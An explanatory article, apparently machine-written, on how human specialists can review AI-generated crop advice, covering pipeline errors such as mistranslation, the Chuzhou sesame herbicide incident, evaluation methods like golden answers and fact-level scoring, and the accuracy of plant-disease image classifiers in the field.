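# Human Expert Review of AI-Generated Crop Advice

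## What AI crop advice is and where a human reviewer can stand

AI crop advice is a diagnosis or recommendation that a machine-learning system gives a farmer or an adviser about growing a crop. Examples include the name of a leaf disease, a planting date, a fertiliser rate and the choice of a pesticide. Some services send the advice straight to the farmer's phone. Others involve a human reviewer who checks the advice and can approve, correct or block it.

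Computers were already giving crop advice in the 1980s, when programmers wrote specialists' decision rules into COMAX, for cotton, and POMME, for apple orchards. *Bridging agronomic science and context specific farm-level advisory through generative AI* (Gakhar, Koo and colleagues, 2026) traces the history from there, and notes that capturing the knowledge stayed expensive and that the programs worked poorly when weather or pests were unexpected. But an agronomist (a specialist in crop and soil science who advises on growing crops) could read the rules before anyone relied on them. The neural networks behind most current systems consist of millions or billions of numbers adjusted by training, and nobody can tell from reading them what the system will recommend next week. A specialist therefore has to check the material that goes into such a system or the advice that comes out.

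### Three kinds of system

An image classifier takes a photograph, typically of a leaf or fruit, and returns the name of a disease, pest or deficiency. Its developers fix a list of possible names and train the classifier on photographs that people have labelled with them. Given a new photograph, the classifier computes a score for every name on the list. The scores usually add up to 1, and the app shows the name with the highest score, often with a ready-made treatment text. If a disease isn't on the list, the app therefore tends to give it the name of something that is, sometimes with a high score. The lists can be long. India's National Pest Surveillance System, for example, covers 66 crops and over 432 types of pest, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. But a leaf photograph doesn't show the roots, the rest of the field or last week's spraying.

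A conversational assistant takes a typed or spoken question, sometimes with a picture, and answers in ordinary language. It relies on a language model, a network trained on a very large body of text to produce text. According to Gakhar and colleagues, a standard image model estimates how likely a disease is, while an assistant can hold a conversation, explain its answer and combine several sources. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT can answer from its training alone. Most services built for farmers add retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model fetches passages from chosen documents and then writes its answer from them.

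*Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang'ombe et al., 2024) describes how this works in FarmerChat, the non-profit Digital Green's assistant. Software splits expert-vetted material (research papers, crop guides, training manuals, a table of banned products) into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts each new question the same way and fetches the passages whose numbers are closest. It then adds details such as crop, location and local weather, and passes everything to the language model.

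The third kind computes a rate: how much seed, fertiliser or pesticide to apply. It takes in soil data, the crop, a yield target and perhaps prices or satellite images, and it returns a number per hectare. Virtual Agronomist, which produces nutrient plans partly from soil fertility data, is one example. A simple nitrogen calculation goes like this:

nitrogen rate = (target yield × nitrogen needed per tonne − nitrogen from the soil) ÷ share of the fertiliser that the crop takes up

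Suppose the target is 6 tonnes per hectare, each tonne needs 20 kg of nitrogen, the soil supplies 60 kg and the crop takes up half of what the farmer spreads. The rate is then (120 − 60) ÷ 0.5, or 120 kg per hectare. If a learned soil map underestimates the soil's supply by 20 kg, the recommendation rises by 40 kg, because dividing by 0.5 doubles the error. More elaborate engines learn a curve of yield against fertiliser and recommend the rate at which the last kilogram adds just enough yield to cover its cost. That rate depends on the curve's slope, not its height, so an engine can forecast harvests well and still recommend a poor rate.

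Pesticide advice should start from the product label, the approved text that states which crops farmers may use a product on, at what dose and when. The rest of the task is converting the label dose to the farmer's equipment. For example, one litre of product in 200 litres of water per hectare means 80 millilitres in a 16-litre knapsack sprayer. A reviewer can redo that calculation in a minute but cannot verify from a desk that the crop in the field is the one on the label.

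Single services increasingly combine several kinds of AI crop advice. Bharat-VISTAAR, a voice assistant the Indian government launched in February 2026, combines the pest surveillance system, advice from farmers' soil health cards and the official crop guides of the Indian Council of Agricultural Research, according to Business Standard's *Shivraj Singh Chouhan to launch AI-enabled Bharat VISTAAR platform tomorrow* (2026). Farmers can reach it by telephone, app or chat, according to The Indian Express' *Bharat-VISTAAR, offering farmers crop support in their languages, goes live today*. Anyone checking a reply from such a service first needs to know which component produced the doubtful part.

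### Use in 2026

The broadest survey is by the consultancy McKinsey, which questioned 5,500 farmers worldwide between April and July 2026. Of these, 17 per cent used generative AI (systems that produce text or images, including the assistants above) for farm-related tasks, and 4 per cent paid for it. Farm-related tasks include more than crop advice, so the share of farmers who get agronomic recommendations this way is probably below 17 per cent. Six per cent named generative AI or AI search as a trusted source for decisions, while agronomists remained a top influence for 56 per cent.

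The 17 per cent figure now circulates with added claims. In TechRadar's *Why general-purpose AI falls short in agriculture*, an executive of the farm-software vendor OneSoil cites Bloomberg for the claim that no other new technology in the sector has as many users. McKinsey's own summary does not include that claim, and it puts biostimulants, products that support plant growth and were also in the survey, at 43 per cent among row-crop farmers.

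American survey results vary widely because the questions differ. The marketing firm MorganMyers found that 75 per cent of farmers and ranchers had used tools such as ChatGPT (JC Post, *Survey*, 2026), but its sample was 166 producers (The AZB, *AI Farming*). Purdue University and CME Group instead asked 400 farmers about the benefits of AI and data-driven tools, and 52 per cent saw no meaningful benefit at present (Fertilizer Daily, 2026).

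Counts from the services themselves need similar care. The Press Information Bureau reports that India's Kisan e-Mitra chatbot had answered more than 9.3 million questions by December 2025 and was handling over 8,000 a day, but its count does not separate questions about crops from questions about government schemes. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) claims over 1 million FarmerChat users in five countries. Devex gives the same number as downloads, and many people who download an app never ask it a question.

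### The path of one question

*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) reports on five assistants that teams developed in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar under the AIEP Initiative, a programme with Gates Foundation funding. In its worked example, the rains are late and a bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, calls the service to ask in Swahili when to plant.

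A speech recognition model first turns her recording into text. Errors can start here, and the next step can make them worse. In Hindi, a speaker may pronounce "mushroom" as "mushraum". One system transcribed this as "machchharon", which the translation model turned into "mosquitoes". The search that followed had nothing to do with the farmer's crop.

The second step is translation into English, because most of the reasoning and most of the good source material is in English. Even perfectly transcribed words can be mistranslated. Paddy, the rice crop, appears in Latin letters as "dhaan" or "dhan", and two of the best translation systems, Google's and India's Bhashini, sometimes rendered it as "money". For Gikuyu, a Kenyan language, the teams recorded more than 500 farmers and trained a speech model that performed very well on its own, but the results were much poorer once they connected it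 to translation. Collis and colleagues suspect that the accent marks on the letters u and i were the cause. The transcripts used different marks for the same sound, which a native speaker can sort out, but the translation models produced substantially different output depending on the mark. Testing the two components separately can easily miss this kind of fault.

Once the question is in English, the system classifies it as one about beans that needs weather data, and requests a forecast from an outside provider. A wrong crop label leads to the wrong documents, and a poor forecast leads to a poor planting date even if the other steps work well. The language model then writes a reply using planting advice and calendars for beans in Kenya. Retrieval can bring up an outdated calendar or one for another region. The model can also hallucinate, producing a fluent statement that the retrieved passages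 do not support. Collis and colleagues recommend retrieval-augmented generation because it gives developers more control over content, but they state explicitly that it is not a full safety mechanism.

The reply is translated into Swahili and converted to speech by a speech synthesis model, and the farmer hears it 5 to 8 seconds after her question. If either step gets a number or a product name wrong, she hears the error even if the English text was right. She may also misunderstand a correct answer. In a survey of more than 800 users of the AIEP services, a third said the information was not easy to understand, and those respondents had more schooling than the average smallholder.

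Errors can also come from information the farmer leaves out, rather than from any component. The farmer gave her crop and county, but not what grew on the plot before, how much fertiliser she had already applied or which inputs she could afford. Collis and colleagues found that facts like these often determine which answer is correct. An assistant that does not ask for them can give textbook advice that is wrong for her plot.

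### The specialists

"An expert checked it" can refer to people with very different skills. The table shows what each kind of expert is usually competent in, though individuals vary a good deal.

| Specialist | Background | Good at checking | Weak at checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agronomist | Training in crop and soil science | Fertiliser plans, varieties, rotations, planting dates | Rare diseases, unfamiliar crops or regions |
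| Certified crop adviser | Practitioner with a professional certificate; the North American programme requires exams, experience and continuing education | Nutrient, soil, water and pest management under local conditions | Diseases that need a laboratory test |
| Extension agent | Field worker, usually public or employed by a charity, often a generalist | Fit with local practice, language, prices and supplies | Unusual diagnoses, exact pesticide doses |
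| Plant pathologist | Scientist who studies plant diseases | Look-alike symptoms, match between treatment and disease organism | Fertiliser rates, farm economics |
| Diagnostic laboratory | Staff who examine physical samples by microscope, culture, antibody or DNA test | Identity of the disease organism | Anything without a sample, urgent questions, what the farmer should do next |

The differences matter most where symptoms overlap. Yellow leaves can come from a virus, a fungus, waterlogging or a lack of nitrogen, and a fungicide helps with only one of these. An agronomist who knows the district may guess well from a photograph. A careful pathologist will often ask for a sample, since some diseases look the same until someone puts them under a microscope. The extension agent may have the least specialised training of the group and yet be the only one who can walk to the field and dig up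 a root. There are few of them, however: Singh and colleagues put Kenya's ratio at between 1,000 and 5,000 farmers per agent. (Some countries also license advisers, which restricts who may sign off certain recommendations.)

### Four positions for a reviewer

In review before sending, a reviewer approves each answer before the farmer receives it. Only this arrangement gives a person the chance to stop any individual error. How many errors the reviewer stops depends heavily on what the screen shows. If it shows only the English text from the middle of the process, the farmer's question about mushrooms has already been changed to one about mosquitoes, and a sound answer about mosquitoes looks fit to approve. Mistakes in the outgoing translation happen after approval. A reviewer who speaks the farmer's language and has both the original recording and the final reply can catch these errors, and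 can call the farmer to ask what grew on the plot last year. Review turns a wait of 5 to 8 seconds into minutes or hours, so the farmer can't ask and get an answer in a single phone call. At Kisan e-Mitra's volume, reviewers would have to approve more than five answers a minute around the clock. In a less strict version, the software serves extension workers, who can filter the advice before passing it on. FarmerChat served extension workers at first, according to the Rockefeller Foundation.

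Escalation means that the system passes selected questions to a person and answers the rest itself. Some places already have staff for this. According to the Press Information Bureau, farmers using India's Kisan Sarathi platform can put questions to experts at the country's farm science centres. Escalation can stop an error only if the selection rule picks out the question that led to it. The rule might be based on a low score from an image classifier or a topic such as pesticides. Rules based on signs of uncertainty will miss confident mistakes. These can follow from a mistranslation, which often produces a clear question about the wrong thing.

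In a sample audit, reviewers check a share of the answers after they have gone out. This is too late for the farmers in the sample, unless the service sends a correction before they act. But an audit can stop errors from being repeated. Once a reviewer notices that "dhan" (paddy) has been mistranslated as "money", developers can fix it for everyone who asks later. Retrieval-augmented generation helps because it leaves a record of which passages the model used. Small samples often miss rare faults. If a fault affects one answer in 200, a random sample of 100 answers has about a 61 per cent chance of containing no example of it (0.995^100). A sample of 600 reduces that chance to about 5 per cent. Finding rare and dangerous faults requires either large samples or samples that deliberately over-represent risky topics.

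In source review, specialists check the documents and standard answers that a system draws on instead of checking each reply. The AIEP teams each used dozens to more than 100 sources, and needed qualified staff to check even the openly available ones for outdated, wrong or irrelevant content. Digital Green has also had reviewers vet golden answers, which specialists write or correct as a standard for training or testing a system. By April 2025 it had 5,000 such question-and-answer pairs for Bihar. One correction to a source can improve thousands of replies without making farmers wait longer. But source review does not address mishearing, mistranslation, failed retrieval or hallucination, and it is not an option for a farmer who asks a general chatbot.

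The value of reviewing content in advance also varies with the kind of system. An image classifier has a limited number of treatment texts, so a pathologist can read them all, but a correct text can still appear under a wrong diagnosis. With a rate engine, an agronomist can check the formula, the coefficients and the label doses once per season, after which only the field data remain in doubt. An assistant writes a new answer each time, so checking its library guarantees the least about the advice it gives.

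## Finding out how often AI crop advice is wrong

### The sesame field in Chuzhou

Some assistants have no vetted library. In July 2026, a 67-year-old farmer named Wu, from Chuzhou in Anhui province, China, asked one of these how to control weeds and insects in his sesame. He sprayed the mixture it suggested and lost 150 mu of seedlings (10 hectares, or about 25 acres). The story spread abroad in August, and several English-language outlets garbled the chemical names so badly that readers could not tell what had gone wrong.

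*农户按AI给的办法喷农药，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), in the Guangzhou newspaper 新快报 (New Express), reprints in full a report by the Chinese outlet Lizhi News. The reporter read Wu's conversation with the app, which on 10 July had produced a complete plan for treating the field by drone with two herbicides, haloxyfop-P-methyl and fomesafen, and two insecticides, thiamethoxam and emamectin benzoate. Haloxyfop kills grasses, but fomesafen kills broad-leaved plants, which include sesame. A local dealer told the reporter that fomesafen is for soybean fields and must not go on sesame. An agricultural technician said that growers can use it in some other crops, but only by aiming the spray at the weeds, never by covering the whole field.

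Tom's Hardware's *Chinese farmer kills 25 acres of crops*, which relied on a machine translation of a Taiwanese report, misnames the herbicides as "flupyrimethalin" and "flusulfasulfaether". TechRadar's *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops after trusting AI* uses the same wrong names, and IBTimes UK's *China Farmer Reportedly Loses Nearly 25 Acres of Sesame* calls them "flupyridine" and "flufenazate". Asia Business Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds* names them correctly. The title of OECD's *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui* (2026), an incident database entry with a machine-written summary, overstates the loss sixfold by giving the area as 150 acres instead of 150 mu.

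The Lizhi text establishes what the app recommended, but the claim that the seedlings failed the day after spraying, faster than the weeds, is Wu's account. The text gives no sum for the loss and mentions neither a field inspection nor a laboratory test. am730's *農夫錯信AI農藥配方除草 150畝芝麻苗一夜枯萎*, a Hong Kong repost of a Taiwanese broadcaster's story, includes the widely repeated estimate of 150,000 yuan and reports a later visit by technicians. Fomesafen is still the probable cause, because it damages sesame in the way Wu described, but nobody has published the dose he used or ruled out residues in the drone's tank. When Wu went back to the app, it named fomesafen as the cause, but this adds little evidence because it was another generated answer.

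The question was also harder than it looks. 刘, 赵 and colleagues (2024), in *我国芝麻田杂草防控现状及建议*, surveyed weeds in China's sesame-growing areas and found 86 species, with only 15 herbicides in use and broad-leaved weeds a common problem. They attribute this to limited research and a severe shortage of usable products. The app gave Wu a complete plan, but given this shortage, a good answer might have been that he could spray against grasses and would have to control the broad-leaved weeds some other way.

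Wu was sceptical at first, but after more than a year of decent answers about fertiliser and spraying, he followed the app without checking. He told the reporter that one reminder to be careful would have saved the crop. A line in small print at the top of the conversation told users to verify the content, but he had never noticed it. The company's customer service said the app has no knowledge base of its own and compiles its answers from public web pages.

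This isn't enough to estimate how often such advice is wrong, because nobody knows how many other farmers asked the same app about sesame and got a sound reply.

### Kinds of error

How many errors someone finds depends on what they count as an error. Five kinds of error come up repeatedly, and they differ in what a reviewer needs in order to notice them.

| Kind of error | Example | What a reviewer needs to spot it |
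|---|---|---|
| False fact | A herbicide that kills sesame, recommended for sesame | Knowledge of the crop and the product |
| Dose or timing outside the product label | Ten times the permitted amount of an insecticide | The current label |
| Right in general, wrong for this field | A full nitrogen rate for a plot that has already had fertiliser | Details that only the farmer can supply |
| Dangerous omission | A spray plan with no waiting period before harvest | A clear idea of what a complete answer contains |
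| Unaffordable advice | A correct treatment that the farmer cannot buy | Local prices and supplies, the farmer's budget |

One answer can fall into several rows. The Chuzhou plan named a product for the wrong crop and, according to Wu, came without a clear warning. It may also have left out a risk to the following season's crop. *2025年春耕备耕植保工作要点*, spring guidance from Heilongjiang province's agriculture department, advises against planting maize, rice, potatoes, vegetables and several other crops within a year of a high dose of fomesafen. Residues probably break down faster in Anhui, which is much warmer than Heilongjiang, but a farmer about to replant would still want to ask about them.

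Advice that farmers can't afford to follow may still be true, so it's debatable whether it counts as an error. Such advice is common. Collis and colleagues report that half of the surveyed AIEP users who had not applied the information gave missing inputs or lack of money as the reason. An agronomist who grades the text of an answer would mark much of that advice as correct.

Errors in AI crop advice vary greatly in how much damage they do. A recommended planting date that is four days late may reduce yield slightly, but the wrong herbicide can destroy the season's crop. Most published scores still count every error equally.

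### Golden answers, agronomists and automatic judges

The usual way to test an assistant is to compare its replies with golden answers to the same questions. The AIEP teams assembled 114 questions with golden answers in English. Agronomists in Kenya and India chose some of the questions and took others from the common ones among the 28,896 that farmers had asked the five services. The teams kept the set private because a model trained on the answers would score too well.

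Agronomists then rated the replies of several language models on factual correctness, comprehensiveness, relevance, actionability and intelligibility. All the models scored very highly, with no statistically significant differences between them. These results are encouraging, but a test with 114 questions can easily miss a modest difference. The teams also found it hard to write non-trivial questions with one correct answer regardless of context. A question whose answer depends on last year's crop makes a poor test item, so a golden set tends to leave out cases where advice is right in general but wrong for a particular field.

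Agronomists' time is expensive, so developers increasingly use a second language model to grade the answers. Collis and colleagues found that such a model gave scores similar to the agronomists' overall, at times slightly lower, but the correlation between the two sets of ratings was only low to medium. Simpler measures that count shared words did worse. Average scores can match even when the model misgrades individual answers. Suppose an agronomist gives nine answers 5 points and a tenth, which contains a dangerous dose, 2 points. A model that gives the dangerous answer 5 and one of the harmless answers 2 produces the same average, 4.7, but misses the dangerous dose.

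The automatic judges may be better than their weak correlation with human scores suggests. When nearly every answer gets high marks, the remaining differences are small and partly a matter of taste, so even a sensible judge will correlate weakly with a human. Collis and colleagues conclude that automatic judges can stand in for experts where a broad assessment is enough, and that seems fair. Their data do not show whether a judge would find the rare harmful answer.

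### Checking one fact at a time

A single overall grade doesn't show what was wrong with an answer. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes DG-Eval, a more detailed method that Digital Green developed. A language model splits both the golden answer and the system's answer into individual facts, then compares the two lists.

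Their example of a golden answer concerns urea, a nitrogen fertiliser, on rice. It contains five facts: apply 120 kg per hectare, split it into two doses, give the first 21 days after transplanting, give the second at 45 days, and make sure the soil is moist. Now imagine that an assistant replies: "Give your rice 120 kg of urea per hectare in two doses, the first three weeks after transplanting and the second at 65 days." That reply has four facts, three of which match, because three weeks is 21 days. The scores are:

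recall = matched facts ÷ facts in the golden answer = 3 ÷ 5 = 60 per cent

precision = matched facts ÷ facts in the reply = 3 ÷ 4 = 75 per cent

F1 = 2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision) = 67 per cent

Recall drops when the reply leaves out something in the golden answer, in this case the moist soil. Precision drops when the reply contains something the golden answer lacks. F1 combines the two. A separate step checks for contradictions, which are facts about the same matter that cannot both be right. Here it should catch the conflict between 65 days and 45 days.

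That separate step is necessary because if the reply had given both dates correctly but recommended 1,200 kg of urea instead of 120, recall would still be 60 per cent and precision 75 per cent. Singh and colleagues give the example of imidacloprid, an insecticide. The golden fact is a dose of 0.5 ml per litre of water, and a reply that recommends 5 ml counts as a high-severity contradiction because the dose is ten times too high.

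Precision also falls when the assistant makes a true statement that the golden answer does not mention. If the assistant had correctly added that well-rotted manure improves the soil, precision would have fallen to 60 per cent. A precision of 64 per cent therefore does not mean that 36 per cent of the statements were false.

Singh and colleagues ran the test on 1,197 questions about farming in Bihar. They compared unmodified models with models they had fine-tuned (trained further) on facts from expert-reviewed answers and, in some cases, also on machine-generated material. Some of the results follow, in per cent.

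| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, as supplied | 13.4 | 94.2 | 23.5 |
| GPT-4o mini, as supplied | 26.2 | 64.3 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, as supplied | 42.1 | 56.2 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned on about 12,000 expert-reviewed examples | 50.3 | 53.3 | 51.8 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on about 130,000 mixed examples | 58.7 | 54.9 | 56.7 |

Llama's precision was 94 per cent because its answers contained very little, and most of what they contained was in the golden answer. Even the best fine-tuned model left out about four in ten of the facts that the specialists had included. Not all of those omissions matter, since the golden answers contain about nine facts on average and a farmer with one narrow question may not need them all. Results also varied by subject. The fine-tuned GPT-4o mini's F1 averaged 61 per cent on irrigation and 45 per cent on harvest timing,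 where the right answer depends on variety, weather and the market.

Four agronomists also compared replies from the two versions of GPT-4o mini without knowing which was which, and preferred the fine-tuned version in 203 of 308 cases. They had to choose one reply even when they saw no difference, and only one agronomist judged each question. Their preferences show that the training helped, but not how often the preferred reply was safe to follow.

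A model's accuracy score depends on what its answers are checked against. Singh and colleagues also scored the same two versions with FActScore, which checks facts against Wikipedia, and with RAGAS, which checks them against retrieved documents. After fine-tuning, the FActScore result fell from 0.72 to 0.68 and the RAGAS result from 0.81 to 0.76, while F1 against the experts' facts rose by nearly 15 percentage points. Wikipedia has little information on when to apply urea in Bihar, so the experts' facts are probably the better reference here. But Digital Green produced those facts, trained the models on material from the same source and then measured the improvement itself, so an outside test would be more convincing.

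### Six contradictions against three

The study's most direct evidence on safety comes from 200 pesticide questions. The models as supplied contradicted the golden answers at a rate of 3.2 per cent. The rate was 1.4 per cent for the fine-tuned models with a second step that rewrites the facts as a friendly reply and adds safety advice. This drop of more than half in the contradiction rate does not necessarily mean that the danger fell by as much.

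The percentages correspond to about six contradictions in one set-up and about three in the other. If both set-ups were equally prone to error, nine contradictions would split at least this unevenly by chance about half the time. Six cases in 200 are compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 6 per cent, and three in 200 with a rate of about 0.3 to 4 per cent. Serious dose errors, of more than twice the recommended amount, occurred at most twice in any condition. Singh and colleagues rightly call the result preliminary and ask for a larger test.

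Another difficulty is that DG-Eval does not count a different method for the same goal as a contradiction, since a farmer can often control a pest in more than one way. In the Chuzhou case, a golden answer on weeds in sesame might recommend hoeing and haloxyfop. A reply that added fomesafen would lose some precision, as it would for adding a harmless tip about manure, but DG-Eval would probably not flag a contradiction unless the golden answer warned against fomesafen by name. A test for pesticide advice should therefore list the products that farmers must not use on each crop, or check each product against its label.

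### What the broadest benchmark measures

The most ambitious public test is AI-AgriBench, launched in January 2026 by a consortium led by the University of Illinois. The consortium includes Bayer Crop Science, John Deere, Microsoft and Digital Green, so some of the members steering the benchmark have an interest in how advisory services score.

GPT-4o mini, rather than farmers, wrote the questions. It received passages from publications of American university extension services and wrote 84,385 question-and-answer pairs from them. Software then removed duplicates, overly technical questions and answers that the passage did not support. Of the remaining pairs, 951 went to specialists with a background in production farming. The consortium had found 31 reviewers, 23 of whom completed their reviews, and it kept 416 pairs.

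The specialists gave only "good" marks to 416 of the 951 pairs, or 44 per cent, even though the model had the source text for every answer and the filters had already run. In 85 cases, one reviewer chose "good" and another "not good" for the same pair. The remaining 56 per cent is not an error rate, because reviewers could also reject a pair for a badly worded question, and the published label counts add up to 829, which leaves 122 pairs unexplained. Still, the specialists wanted changes or disagreed with each other in a large share of cases.

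Three language models compare each system's replies with the 416 golden answers and grade accuracy, relevance, completeness and conciseness. Several systems scored above 95 per cent for accuracy, more than half scored above 90, and scores were high across all topics. Adding retrieval from farming documents did not significantly improve the accuracy of the leading models. Results on 146 questions drawn from documents published after September 2024 were close to those on the full set. These documents were probably not in the training data of the models tested on them, so it is unlikely that the models were mostly repeating memorised text.

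These are strong results, but two design choices raise the scores. The filters discarded the most technical questions, and the consortium kept only pairs whose answers reviewers had approved, which removed disputed matters. The version released in January also leaves out seed selection, the choice of input products and any decision that depends on a particular farm's data, so it would not have included Wu's question about what to spray from a drone. In the Center for Digital Agriculture's *Building Trust in AI Agronomy Through Transparent Benchmarking*, the consortium's director, Vikram Adve, says the models understand agronomy deeply and that farmers' real questions require further abilities, which later versions of the benchmark will test.

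This also explains how leading models can score around 90 per cent for completeness in Illinois while GPT-4o recalled 28.5 per cent of the golden facts for Bihar. The Illinois questions are general and are based on American documents of a kind common on the web, whereas the Bihar answers contain local doses and dates. Newer models may also account for some of the gap, but no published study has run the same models on both tests.

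### Whether better models make review unnecessary

Test scores have risen. In 2023, Tzachor and colleagues tested GPT on technical advice for cassava farmers in Nigeria. Their paper in *Nature Food* described its shortcomings and proposed keeping human experts in the design process. The same year, Silva and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *GPT-4 as an Agronomist Assistant?* that GPT-4 answered 93 per cent of questions correctly on exams that count towards renewing an agronomist's certificate, up from 88 per cent for earlier general-purpose models. Several systems now score close to the maximum on a benchmark that requires answers several paragraphs long.

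There is a serious case for leaving the reviewer out. Agronomists in the AIEP test found little to criticise in the replies they read. Reviewers disagree with each other, so their corrections will sometimes make a good answer worse, and an answer that waits for approval may arrive too late to use. The Chuzhou case is weak evidence against this view because Lizhi News does not name the app, and a leading model might have recognised that fomesafen kills sesame.

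This case is persuasive for general questions, such as how a disease spreads or why a soil needs lime. The evidence gives little reason to expect that an agronomist reading every such answer would find much to correct, at least when the answers are in English and about well-documented crops.

It is much weaker for decisions about a particular field. No model can deduce what the farmer spread last month from agronomic knowledge alone. This kind of error could become less common if models could ask farmers for such details, an ability Collis and colleagues list among the improvements they hope for, but higher examination scores alone won't reduce it. Pesticide advice also goes out of date. Singh and colleagues point out that approvals and resistance patterns change within one to three years. A model's training data can't include later withdrawals, so the model needs access to a current register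 to account for them. That access may well do more for safety than a more capable model or a reviewer working from memory.

A service that answers 8,000 crop questions a day and gets 1 per cent of them seriously wrong gives 80 bad answers a day. If a new model cuts the rate to 0.1 per cent, the service still gives eight. Each of those may do more harm than before, because farmers who have had a year of good answers are less likely to check, as happened with Wu.

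Nobody has published a good estimate of how often a 2026 model names the wrong product or dose for a real farmer's field. The Bihar tests used older models and found a handful of contradictions, and the Illinois benchmark does not cover product choice. A service operator can get a better estimate by sampling real questions from its own records, including the original recordings, and oversampling those about pesticides. The operator can have an agronomist call farmers for missing details, then count errors by kind and severity. It should report the number of cases as well as the percentage, because even 200 pesticide answers with no serious errors would be compatible with a true serious-error rate of about 1.5 per cent.

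## Comparing automated diagnosis with the specialists who would check it

A spray recommendation can suit the diagnosed disease and still be wrong because the plant has a different problem. Many farmers now get diagnoses from software that analyzes a photograph, so anyone setting up a review needs to know how often the software diagnoses correctly and whether a specialist would do better with the same photograph.

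### How a classifier reaches a diagnosis

*TinyCNN* (Ho-Lam and Nguyen, 2026) describes an image classifier for phones that is small enough to follow from start to finish. Each of its 38 labels is either a crop with a particular disease or a healthy crop.

Software first shrinks the photograph to 224 by 224 pixels. The classifier slides 64 small filters across it, each covering 3 by 3 pixels, which respond to simple features such as edges, textures and changes of colour. Four further stages combine these responses into larger patterns, perhaps a brown spot with a yellow ring. The classifier then averages the strength of each pattern over the whole picture, which leaves 256 numbers, and computes a score z for every name as a weighted sum of them. A last formula turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

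share of a name = exp(z of that name) ÷ sum of exp(z) over all names

If there were only three possible diseases, with scores of 4, 2 and 1, their shares would be about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. The 84 per cent compares the top-scoring disease only with the other two, so it is not the probability that the plant has that disease.

Shrinking the picture loses detail. If a photograph shows half a metre of plant, each pixel in the shrunken version covers more than 2 millimetres, and a mite or a very young lesion disappears. The averaging also includes the background, so a table top or a patch of soil can influence the diagnosis as much as the leaf does.

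### From laboratory photographs to the field

Researchers often train classifiers on PlantVillage, a public collection of about 54,000 leaf photographs, mostly taken in controlled conditions and often against a clean background. Ho-Lam and Nguyen trained three classifiers on it and tested them on 252 pictures from PlantDoc, where light, angle and background vary. The accuracy of the best one, MobileNetV2, fell from 99.77 to 28.57 per cent. *A Dual-Side Synergistic LoRA Framework for Full-Chain Fine-Tuning of Qwen2.5-VL* cites a similar fall that Mohanty and colleagues found years earlier. *GreenAid*, a paper on another diagnosis system, cites more recent methods whose accuracy falls less. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses.

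| Classifier | New PlantVillage photographs | Photographs from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Mohanty and colleagues | 99.35 | 31.4 (web images) |
| MobileNetV2 | 99.77 | 28.57 (PlantDoc) |
| ResNet18 | 99.67 | 26.98 (PlantDoc) |
| TinyCNN | 98.88 | 13.10 (PlantDoc) |
| Salman and colleagues | about 99 | 68 (PlantDoc) |
| An ensemble (several classifiers together) | 99.69 | 83 (FieldPlant), 60 (PlantDoc) |

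PlantDoc probably exaggerates the fall. According to *A Data-Centric Review of Plant Disease Datasets* (2026), most of its pictures come from the internet, some show laboratory settings and many have watermarks. The dataset also contains copies of the same picture labelled as different diseases, so no classifier can get both copies right. *Description-Guided CLIP Adaptation with Local Evidence Calibration for Few-Shot Plant Disease Recognition* (2026) had to remove these copies before using the dataset. But poor labels can't account for a loss of 71 percentage points, because another method scores 68 per cent on the same dataset.

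To find the cause, Ho-Lam and Nguyen mapped which parts of a picture most influenced the score. These were mostly in the background, even when the diagnosis was correct. They attribute this to shortcut learning. If someone photographed every leaf with a certain disease on the same table, the colour of the table would predict the label during training but not on a farm.

Accuracy also falls in tests that don't use PlantVillage. Alshehhi, Han and Anwer (2026), in *AgroGround*, trained a small vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) on eight agricultural collections. Asked to pick the right name from four, it was correct on 74.9 per cent of the pictures. They then retrained it repeatedly, each time leaving out one collection and testing on it, and accuracy dropped to 56.1 per cent. The model had scored 51.6 per cent before this training, so most of the improvement did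 not carry over to pictures from a new source.

*Multimodal Deep Learning and Foundation Models*, a review, lists other differences between places, including camera, crop variety, climate and disease stage. It criticises the common practice of splitting one collection at random into training and test pictures, since both sets then share the same fields and cameras. *Robust Plant Disease Diagnosis with Few Target-Domain Samples* (2025) uses a stricter design. Its 223,073 expert-labelled photographs of cucumber, tomato and aubergine leaves come from 23 fields, and for nearly all diseases the training and test pictures come from different fields. A service choosing a classifier should ask the vendor for this kind of test.

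Automated diagnosis can be highly accurate in the field when the task is narrow. In *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2026), two classifiers agreed on 686 of 715 photographs from a field robot, and 99.6 per cent of those shared diagnoses were correct. The classifiers chose among only three possible answers, and the test pictures came from the same dataset as the training pictures. A company that monitors one crop with one type of camera may have similar conditions, but a public app that accepts photographs of any crop from any phone does not.

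An average can also hide whether a classifier tends to miss disease or raise false alarms. *EfficientNet-CBAM-prototype* reports 77 per cent accuracy on 35 tomato leaves photographed in the field. The classifier caught 92 per cent of the diseased leaves but wrongly flagged six of the ten healthy ones. The sample is tiny, but the false alarm rate would matter more than overall accuracy to a farmer with a mostly healthy crop.

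### Photographs from real consultations

*MIRAGE* (Dongre, Gui and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from the archive of Ask Extension, an American online service where university extension staff or trained volunteers answer questions from the public. One part gives a model the user's question and photographs and asks it to name the plant, insect or disease. GPT-4.1 did best of 22 models, giving the expert's answer in 43.9 per cent of cases. Adding the place and date improved this by only 1.6 percentage points, although both can rule out many pests.

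A specialist who lacks a fact can ask for it. Another part of MIRAGE tests whether a model can tell when to answer and when to ask the user a question first. The best model chose correctly about 63 per cent of the time. When Dongre and colleagues supplied a list of the known and missing facts, a simple rule gave the correct choice 98 per cent of the time. The models' main difficulty was evidently noticing that a fact was missing. Most of the questions came from gardeners and smallholders, so the scores may not apply to large commercial farms.

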